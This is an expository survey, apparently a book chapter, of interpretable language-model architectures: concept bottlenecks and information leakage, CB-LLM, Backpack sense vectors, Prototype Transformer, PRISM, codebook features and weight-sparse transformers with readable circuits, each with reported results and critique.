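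Even when an encoder is trained without the task labels, its concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was always "no". A second network, given only these two scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance carries information about the digit's shape.

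In another experiment, the label depended on three unrelated concepts, but the model included only two of them as named concepts. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes learned the named ones instead. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

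### Three repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to use hard concepts, so that f accepts only yes or no and the difference between 0.93 and 0.61 disappears. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiments, a hard model identified the species correctly for 79.5% of birds, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model, which passed on its scores unrounded. The soft models' explanations were much worse. One of them identified the species correctly for 82.1% of birds but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1%. Average accuracy can hide this, because an error rate of 3% still means three or four wrong attributes per bird.

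Part of the hard model's disadvantage came from predicting each concept separately, so it could not learn that "fur" rules out "scales". Havasi and colleagues had it predict the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This raised species accuracy to 81.7%, and the share of birds for which the model got every attribute right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. Hard concepts still don't fully guarantee that a prediction relies only on what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data.

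Hard concepts also cannot supply information that the list lacks, and a hard model with only "fur" and "tail" would never learn to separate cats from dogs. The second repair is a side channel, a set of extra units without names that carry whatever the concepts miss. The cost is that part of the prediction has no explanation. Havasi and colleagues estimate the size of that part with a completeness score:

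C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. C is the information that the concepts c contain about the label y, as a share of the information that c and the input x contain together. A score of 1 means that the side channel adds no information about the label. Users can also switch off the side channel, which lowers accuracy but gives a prediction that the concepts explain fully. Havasi and colleagues also found that a bird model with both of their additions took between five and six times as long to train as a soft model, and a hospital model about nineteen times as long.

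The third repair replaces each score with a vector. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and averages them, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present. If the vectors for "white wings" are (2, 1) and (0, −1) and the probability is 0.1, then f receives 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (0.2, −0.8). If an expert sees white wings and sets the probability to 1, f receives (2, 1) instead. During training, the software makes such corrections at random for a quarter of the concepts, so f learns to respond to them.

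These models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks in most tests, and corrections improved them further. However, a concept's contribution is no longer simply its score times a weight, because each concept now reaches f as many numbers instead of one. The network also computes both vectors from each image, so they can contain much more than the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "white wings" formed smaller clusters by species. They present this as a sign of rich meaning, but it is also information about the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark from June, supports the concern about label information. It reports excess label information of 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, in a single run of each. An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of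 from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not show that the concepts explain the prediction.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes.

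Earlier results on side channels seemed to conflict. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2022 that corrections had little effect on models with extra unnamed units, whereas Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked well. The 2026 paper suggests that the difference comes from training. Havasi's label predictor learned from the true concepts, so it had to use them. Espinosa Zarlenga generalizes this by inserting the true concepts during training and adding a penalty based on how well the model then predicts the label.

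He tested the penalty on birds, using a model with 500 unnamed units and only 22 of the 112 attributes. The model identified 73.3% of the species, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with minimal leakage, and it responded well to corrections. For each species, he also compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as two versions of the minimal-leakage model shared. Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

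This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections. His claim that leaky models are no less interpretable is weaker. He says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions. But such a model computes its answer entirely from the concepts, so they do explain it, even if it is often wrong. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed units also contribute, and a list of the largest weights does not show their total contribution for a particular bird. A user who needs an accurate bird guide would reasonably choose the leaky model, but a refused loan applicant who is entitled to the actual reasons might prefer the non-leaky one.

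### Where the list of concepts comes from

The original models relied on human annotation. The full bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels. These were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority answer for each species. This introduced new errors. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind may still be labeled "striped breast".

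A method that takes less human work is to ask a language model which features distinguish each class. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses such lists for images and takes the usual next step, scoring each concept with a model such as CLIP, which maps pictures and phrases into the same space. The score for "striped chest", for example, is the similarity between the photograph and that phrase. Nobody has to label any concepts, but the scores are only as good as the model that produces them. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) object that earlier methods ignore how unreliable a language model's concept labels can be. Their method estimates the uncertainty of each label and accounts for it in training.

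*Concept Flow Models* (2026) mathematically describes another weakness of long automatic lists. If a weighted sum of the d numbers in an image representation can separate the classes, then replacing the concepts with random vectors will very probably still give scores that separate them, once the number of vectors is on the order of d. High accuracy with a list that long is therefore no evidence that the concept names mean anything.

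*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests this by scrambling the CLIP similarities that a model's concepts learn from. A model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. In these tests, a widely used bottleneck without human concept labels leaked strongly. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

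### CB-LLM as a text classifier

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the design to language models and called the result CB-LLM. The version for classification starts from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and adds a concept layer in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. For restaurant reviews, "overpriced" belongs to the negative class and "generous portion sizes" to the positive one. The four datasets had between 208 and 476 concepts each.
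2. A smaller model turns every concept and every text into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the concept score. This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets. Asking a language model about each pair of text and concept would have taken some 267 million queries for one of them.
3. The software corrects the scores by setting negative ones to zero, along with those of any concept that ChatGPT listed under a different class from the text's true label.
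4. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the class as a weighted sum of the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

CB-LLM was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models. It scored 98.1% on Yelp reviews and 94.5% on news topics, compared with 97.8% and 95.1% for standard RoBERTa. Without the third step, its scores fell to 93.1% and 90.1%.

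The third step is suspect because it lets the review's label affect the concept targets. A favourable review that complains about the bill gets a target of zero for "overpriced" because the review is favourable. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which makes the explanation "negative because overpriced" partly circular. By the definition above, this is leakage in the training data, and it accompanies an average accuracy gain of about 3.5 points.

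Sun and colleagues demonstrate the model by deleting "overpriced" from the final layer, since people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices. It may have misjudged the other 564, or the "overpriced" unit may have been responding to something other than price.

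The researchers also paid people to rate how well each unit's name matched the texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.1 out of 5, and a rival bottleneck averaged 2.8. The rival had learned from only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset, because labelling more would have been too expensive. These ratings measure whether the names seem right to people, although Sun and colleagues call them a test of faithfulness. The deletion experiment is closer to a real test of faithfulness because it intervenes on the model.

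### CB-LLM as a text generator

A text generator has to choose every word, including "the" and "of", and no list of concepts covers everything it needs. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a concept layer and an unlabelled layer side by side. The outputs of the two layers together form the h in ℓ_y = h · W_y, so some of the numbers in h stand for named concepts. The later Steerling-8B also has a concept bottleneck.

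In the main experiments, the concepts were the datasets' labels. The news model's four concepts were world, sport, business and technology. Ordinary training does little to make such a model use its concept layer, because the unlabelled layer can learn the topic too. If it does, the model may keep writing about business even when someone turns up "sport".

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system are trained against each other. One loss trains a small classifier to predict the topic from the unlabelled layer. A second loss trains the unlabelled layer to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible. This second loss is Σ p log p over those probabilities. For four topics, it is 0 when the classifier is certain and reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every topic gets 25%. Training also uses the usual next-token prediction loss, the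 concept loss, and a penalty that keeps the concept weights sparse. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

To test the result, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write without a prompt, and used another classifier to check the topic or sentiment of the output. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the original Llama 3 assigns the text a lower probability.

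| | Film reviews | Yelp | News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity of CB-LLM | 116 | 13 | 18 | 38 |
| Without adversarial training | 59 | 12 | 18 | 35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 85 | 7 | 13 | 42 |

Adversarial training made steering much more reliable on all four datasets. It reduced fluency only slightly on three of them, but roughly doubled perplexity on film reviews. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity from ordinary Llama 3 unimportant, because perplexity can reach about 500 when text stops being fluent. However, their model's perplexity on Yelp was twice that of ordinary Llama 3.

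The steering scores show that large changes to the concept units can control the text, but not how much those units contribute to ordinary sentences. A model with four named topics must get most of its vocabulary and grammar from the unlabelled layer. That layer may also still contain the topic, because it was trained to defeat a linear classifier, which could have missed information encoded nonlinearly.

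Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept units, two that detect whether a request is harmless or harmful and two that make the reply harmless or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies matched the chosen setting about 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the units can also make the chatbot toxic.

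## Backpack and Prototype Transformer: language models made of inspectable vectors

CB-LLM's text generators still depended on an unlabeled layer for most of their language. Another approach lets a language model form its own internal vocabulary during training, but restricts the architecture so that people can look up what each item does. Nobody has to list concepts in advance. People or other models name the items afterwards, and the names can be wrong.

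### Sixteen fixed vectors for every word

In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues give every word 16 sense vectors. Unlike an ordinary transformer, which revises a word's vector to fit the context, a Backpack never revises a sense vector and only changes how much it counts. The final representation is

h = Σ_j Σ_m α_jm · s_m(x_j), with every α_jm ≥ 0

Here x_j is the j-th word of the text so far (strictly, the j-th token), s_m(x_j) is that word's m-th sense vector, and α_jm is the weight of that vector in this text. The model then computes logits in the usual way, as ℓ_y = h · W_y. Since h is a sum, each logit is also a sum:

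ℓ_y = Σ_j Σ_m α_jm · (s_m(x_j) · W_y)

The number in brackets depends only on the sense vector and the candidate token y, so it is the same in every text. A list of these numbers for the whole vocabulary is a global explanation of the sense vector. The weights change from text to text and provide the local explanation. Because no weight is negative, a sense vector that raises a word's logit in one text cannot lower it in another.

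In this invented example, each word has only two sense vectors and the next word can only be "loan" or "mud". For each of the two senses, the weights add up to 1 across the words of the text. The effects on "loan" and "mud" are global, and the last two columns are local.

| Sense vector | Effect on "loan" | Effect on "mud" | Weight in "river bank" | Weight in "savings bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
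| bank, first | +4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| bank, second | 0 | +3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| river, first | 0 | +1 | 0.9 | |
| river, second | 0 | +2 | 0.2 | |
| savings, first | +2 | 0 | | 0.2 |
| savings, second | +1 | 0 | | 0.9 |
| **Logit of "loan"** | | | **0.4** | **4.5** |
| **Logit of "mud"** | | | **3.7** | **0.3** |

The model gives "mud" a probability of 96% after "river bank" and "loan" 99% after "savings bank". We can predict from the table that setting the first sense of "bank" to zero will lower the logit of "loan" after "savings bank" by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and its probability to 73%. This prediction is exact because a separate network computes the weights, so editing a sense vector does not change them.

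Real sense vectors seldom match dictionary meanings. One of the vectors for "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", another favours "replication" and "citation", and a third favours "settled".

### Performance against an ordinary transformer

The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters. An ordinary transformer that sets the weights on the sense vectors accounted for 124 million of these, and the sense vectors accounted for nearly all the rest. Hewitt and colleagues compared this Backpack with a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same 52 billion tokens of web text.

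| Test | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Long-range word prediction (LAMBADA) | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| English grammar (BLiMP) | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack therefore predicted text about as well as the transformer inside it would have alone, but it was worse at grammar, had 37% more parameters and took about 1.4 times as long to run. It needed several vectors per word. In a shorter training run with a smaller model, perplexity was about 39 with one sense vector per word and 26 with sixteen.

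These are very small models, and Hewitt and colleagues say they do not know whether the design would remain competitive at larger sizes. Later papers use the sense vectors in other ways. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) fine-tunes them to correct a model's behaviour, and *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) aligns mixtures of them across languages.

### Turning down a stereotype

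An edit to a sense vector applies wherever the word appears, and Hewitt and colleagues used this to reduce gender bias. While reading the word lists, they noticed that sense 10 of many occupations expressed a stereotype. For "nurse", it made "She" more likely and "himself" less likely, and for "developer", it made "She" less likely. They tested about 40 occupations in sentence openings such as "My nurse said that", and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by that of the less likely one, so an unbiased model would average 1.

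The unedited Backpack averaged 4.34. Setting sense 10 to zero reduced the average to 2.88, and turning it down by an amount learned for each occupation on separate sentences reduced the average to 2.16. The ordinary transformer started at 7.02, and a comparable edit to its word vectors lowered that only to 6.72. The researchers could not explain why the Backpack was less biased before editing.

The edit worked well in these sentences, but they were simple, with a single occupation and an obvious place for a pronoun. At a ratio of 2.16, the edited model still favoured one pronoun by about two to one. Some of the remaining bias may lie in other sense vectors, and some may lie in the weights, because the network that sets the weights still receives the word "nurse".

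Other edits changed what the model wrote about. When the researchers replaced the Apple associations in the sense vectors of "MacBook" with HP associations, the model wrote about HP's computers in the few samples they published. Giving more weight to the sense vectors related to a chosen topic increased the share of texts on that topic from 7% to 35%.

### The network that sets the weights

The weights describe the last step exactly, but they come from a 124-million-parameter transformer that is as opaque as any other. In the example, we can see that the second sense of "bank" has a weight of 0.8 after "river", but not how the network computed it. This is a serious gap when meaning depends on how words combine. The sense vectors of "good" are the same after "not", so the network has to detect the negation and move weight to other vectors. A reader would see the new weights but not what caused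 them.

The weights could also make the apparent meanings of the vectors irrelevant. Representations in the largest Backpack have 768 dimensions, and a text of 48 different words supplies 48 × 16 = 768 sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that, if that many vectors are independent, a sufficiently complex network could use them as an arbitrary basis, combining them into almost any representation regardless of what each one seems to mean. Bottleneck models with long, automatically generated lists of concepts have the same weakness. The ban on negative weights limits this freedom, and the edits to sense 10 had the effect that its word lists suggested, so the trained model probably does not work entirely this way. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

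### Prototypes in place of self-attention

A Backpack leaves a complete transformer in place to set its weights. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), change the transformer itself. They replace self-attention, the part that moves information between positions in a text. Self-attention compares each position with every earlier one. Their model, ProtoT, has 32 learned vectors called prototypes in each layer instead, and each prototype controls one channel through which information can pass. At every position, a layer does the following:

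1. It compares the vectors of the earlier tokens with each prototype and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1 for each token. Each token writes its information into the 32 channels according to these shares.
2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what the tokens wrote into it, in which older tokens count for less.
3. The layer compares the current token with the same prototypes, after a learned transformation, to decide how much the token reads from each channel.

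The content of channel k at position i is

c_k = Σ_j β_k^(i−j) · w_jk · v_j / Σ_j β_k^(i−j) · w_jk

where j runs over the earlier tokens, v_j is the information from token j, w_jk is the share that it wrote into the channel, and β_k is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each prototype. A contribution loses half its weight every −ln 2 / ln β_k tokens. With β_k = 0.87, this half-life is five tokens. If "women" wrote a share of 0.8 ten tokens ago and "girls" wrote 0.4 five tokens ago, both now have a weight of 0.2 and the channel contains the midpoint of the two.

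This averaging should make prototypes readable. If two unrelated meanings share a channel, the average blurs them, so training favours keeping them apart. Different half-lives also let channels specialise in nearby or distant context. For example, a prototype with a half-life of 5 tokens responded to phrases like "in the" and "of the", while one with a half-life of 12 responded to phrases about transformation, such as "converted to". Across all prototypes, however, short half-lives were only weakly linked to repetitive local patterns (correlation −0.22).

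ProtoT's computation grows linearly with the length of the text because it can store two running sums per channel and update them for each new token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one self-attention head makes about 500,000 comparisons, whereas a ProtoT layer makes 64,000, half for writing and half for reading. At 10,000 tokens, the numbers are 50 million and 640,000. In practice, self-attention runs on much better optimised software, and ProtoT became faster only at about 32,000 tokens.

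### How well ProtoT performs

Yordanov and colleagues used a small model with 6 layers and about 12 million parameters to tune the design and test longer contexts. Most of their other results come from a larger model with 12 layers of width 512, which suggests roughly 40 million parameters. They trained it on a web dataset of 250 million tokens and compared it with a transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA and with Mamba and DeltaNet, two other designs whose compute grows linearly with text length. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The Elo ratings are based on a small language model's judgments of pairs of generated texts.

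| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT was clearly worse than the transformer at predicting text and on GLUE. Its higher Elo rating is weak evidence of better writing, since its 46-point lead means it would win only about 57% of comparisons. In one published sample, all four models soon began repeating statements about the risks of prostate cancer.

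ProtoT's efficiency on long texts also has a drawback, because all the information a token gets from earlier text has to pass through 32 averages. Extending the small models' context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens slightly improved the transformer's perplexity, from 62.7 to 61.9, but worsened ProtoT's from 80.7 to 83.0. Doubling the width of the representations helped more than doubling the number of prototypes.

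### Silencing the prototype for "women"

Yordanov and colleagues looked for prototypes that stood for concepts by examining the texts that activated each one most strongly. In the tenth layer, one prototype responded to words such as "women" and "girls", and another to "man" and "boy". They blocked all writing into one of these channels and measured how the probability of "women" changed. The table shows relative changes, so −16.6% means a fall from 3.2% to about 2.7%.

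| Subject of the sentence | Usual probability of "women" | "Female" channel blocked | "Male" channel blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in sport | 3.2% | −16.6% | +17.0% |
| Science and technology | 4.2% | +1.4% | +7.1% |
| Protection from violence | 13.5% | −2.3% | −1.0% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.1% | +3.5% | +2.2% |
| Climate change | 11.9% | −1.7% | −2.6% |

The researchers chose the sentence in the first row because it activated the "female" prototype more than any other sentence did. The edit appears to work there, and blocking an unrelated channel in the same sentence changed the probability by only 2.3%. In the remaining sentences, which a language model wrote, the effects were small and went in both directions. The researchers call the edits "highly surgical" because overall perplexity changed by less than 1%, but such a small side effect is less impressive when the intended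 effect is also small.

Blocking a prototype for New Zealand had a more consistent effect, lowering the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 10% on average. The researchers also trained the model three times and found a COVID-19 prototype each time, which suggests that such prototypes do not form by accident. However, blocking this prototype could make "COVID" either more or less likely. In one of the three models, the probability rose by 27% in a sentence about hospitals and fell by 22% in one about rehabilitation.

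These mixed results make sense given the design. A Backpack's sense vector has a fixed effect on every word's logit, but a ProtoT prototype only controls which information passes through a channel. Ordinary opaque layers then process that information, so the prototype's effect on the output can differ from one sentence to the next.

### Prototypes at the output

PRISM, a newer model introduced in *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), restores the fixed effect on the vocabulary. It keeps the transformer with its self-attention and places the prototypes at the very end, where it rewrites the final representation as a weighted sum of a few prototypes plus a residual. Each prototype therefore adds a fixed pattern of logits, scaled by a non-negative weight. The researchers, from Harvard and Guide Labs, trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Average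 accuracy on standard benchmarks was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models.

Such a decomposition can be meaningless if the residual accounts for most of the prediction. In a small PRISM trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the prediction loss by 0.6, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.1, so the readable part mattered more. But as in a Backpack, an opaque transformer determines which prototypes are active.

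Ley and colleagues also tested whether this structure has to form during training. When they added prototypes to a finished model and fine-tuned it, the prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct next token. In a model trained with prototypes from the start, they supplied 94%, with almost the same prediction loss. This is direct evidence, though only from a small model, that building in the structure early can make more of the output readable without making predictions much worse.

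### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) make a pretrained model use a discrete vocabulary inside its layers. They replace a component's output with the sum of the few vectors, or codes, most similar to it in a learned codebook of typically 10,000. A code is either on or off, so it cannot carry extra information in its strength as a concept score can. Eight codes carry at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers. They then fine-tune the model to work within this limit. A 410-million-parameter model with eight codes per attention head correctly predicted 46.7% of tokens in Wikipedia articles, down from 50.5% and about level with an ordinary model of 160 million parameters. It also ran at about half the speed. But switching on the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from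 7.5% to 95%. Gao and colleagues consider the method's behavior in larger models an open question.

### Who names the vectors

In all of these designs, the names come after training and have no effect on the model. Hewitt and colleagues named the Backpack's senses after reading the top words for each one. The same sense number tends to play a similar role for many words, so they could give it a single name, such as "relatedness" for sense 12 and "verb objects" for sense 14. Human ratings give these two labels some independent support. Similarity in sense 12 had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings of how closely words are related, compared with 0.67 for the word vectors of a model with 6 billion parameters. Sense 14 matched ratings of verbs better than any other sense they reported. The editing experiment supports the gender label for sense 10, but the label is incomplete, because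 for "developer" that sense also lowers "corruption" and "HR". Hewitt and colleagues warn that a list of top words gives only a small view of a vector, since the vector affects the whole vocabulary.

Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most activated each ProtoT prototype, with the strongest tokens marked. GPT-5.1 named the main theme, rated its distinctness on a scale from 1 to 10, and counted how many texts contained it and how many unrelated themes appeared. The researchers repeated this for the LLaMA-style transformer's attention heads, for features that a sparse autoencoder had found in that transformer, and for random sets of sentences.

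| Source of the texts | Distinctness | Texts with the main theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder (better of two selections) | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The prototypes scored highest, but an average of nearly four themes per prototype hardly suggests one concept each. Some were very clear, such as one for negative contractions like "don't" and "can't", but another got the vague label "educational or expository texts" and a 4 for distinctness. The test is also lenient, since GPT-5.1 found a "theme" in four out of ten of the random sentences. It graded each name on the same texts it had used to invent the name, so the scores do not show whether the name would predict what activates the prototype in new text. PRISM's names were tested even less. Claude Sonnet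 4 wrote them from each prototype's favoured tokens and typical contexts, and Ley and colleagues describe them only as a convenience for navigation.

Tamkin and colleagues named their codes by reading the texts that activated them, but they also ran a test with known answers. They generated sequences of digits from an artificial system with 100 states and trained a small codebook model to predict them. When a code for a particular state was active, the system was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state. This is the strongest evidence in any of these papers that the names are accurate, although the codebook made the model much worse at its task. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for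 the original model.

English has no such list of correct answers. For the Wikipedia model, the researchers wrote search patterns for simple features, such as years beginning with 2, and found that codes matched them with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. They acknowledge that this comparison may have favoured the codes, because they had chosen ones that already looked easy to interpret. A code with a sensible name may also be active in an unexpected place. In the model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could respond to the word "the" instead of the "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information about a word at neighbouring positions.

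## Weight-sparse transformers: fewer connections, readable circuits

Backpacks, ProtoT and codebooks make some of a model's vectors readable, but ordinary layers still compute which of those vectors become active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves readable by training language models in which nearly every weight is zero. They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that carry out one task.

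### Superposition

Single neurons are hard to read, probably in part because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "past tense" or "inside a string".

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but needs three features: "quote", "bracket" and "comma". It can give them directions spaced evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the layer's two numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If the text contains only a quote, the layer holds (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Later units that ignore negative readings get the right answer. If a quote and a bracket occur together, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement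 works well as long as features rarely occur together.

The drawback is that the first of the two numbers now takes part in all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will find that it responds to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced this effect deliberately. They trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to be active at once, then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original ones.

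Dense connections add to the problem. In an ordinary layer, every neuron takes every number in the representation as input, so a neuron in a model 2,048 numbers wide has 2,048 incoming weights. Some of those weights are useful, while others exist only because features overlap. Tracing a behaviour backwards means following thousands of connections into one neuron, and thousands more into each neuron before it.

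Ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. But even if the list of active neurons is short, the dense connections between them still need explaining.

### Training with most weights at zero

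The OpenAI models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next training step still updates it and may make it large enough to keep.

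With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many units. The researchers also let only about a quarter of the units be active at each point. They left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow another, whose entries people can read directly. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

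### Pruning a model down to one task

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and a third is to close a list with one bracket or two.

A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the representation. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than those in many earlier studies, which treated a whole attention head as one unit.

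Pruning gives every node a switch. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. A second round of training then adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target is usually a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

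When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit, the model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit, so it is also necessary, and the model has no good backup elsewhere. The sufficiency result is weaker evidence than it seems, because pruning selects circuits for sufficiency.

### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code contains an opening bracket and a double quotation mark, then some text, and the model now has to close the string:

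1. The model looks up the vector for the opening token. The token for a bracket with a double quotation mark has a different vector from the one with a single mark.
2. In the first layer, two neurons read this vector. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer decides which earlier tokens to read from. It uses the quote detector to decide, so it attends to the opening mark and mostly ignores the text in between.
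4. The head copies the classifier's value from the opening mark to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

As an example of the third step with invented numbers, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. Attention turns scores into shares the same way a model turns logits into probabilities, so the opening mark's share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 88%. If the classifier's value is +1 at a double mark and 0 at the other tokens, the end of the string receives +0.88. With a single mark, whose value is −1, it receives −0.88.

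This explanation covers the whole route from input to output, but not everything the units involved do. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not. The researchers studied just three tasks by hand, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

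### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The list-closing task is better evidence that a circuit can explain a model, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, which needs two closing brackets.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket among 10. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. It did, even without any pruning, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make the model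 classify a flat list as nested, and it did.

The circuit for variable types was harder to understand. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it as a set or string. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues could describe these steps but not every unit involved.

### Smaller circuits, much more computing

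For each task, the researchers compared the smallest circuits in a sparse model with those in a dense model that had about the same pretraining loss, so both predicted Python about equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. A smaller circuit gives a person less to inspect, but size is only a proxy for readability because a small circuit can still consist of obscure units.

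Making a model sparser without making it larger shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves predictions, because the model can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

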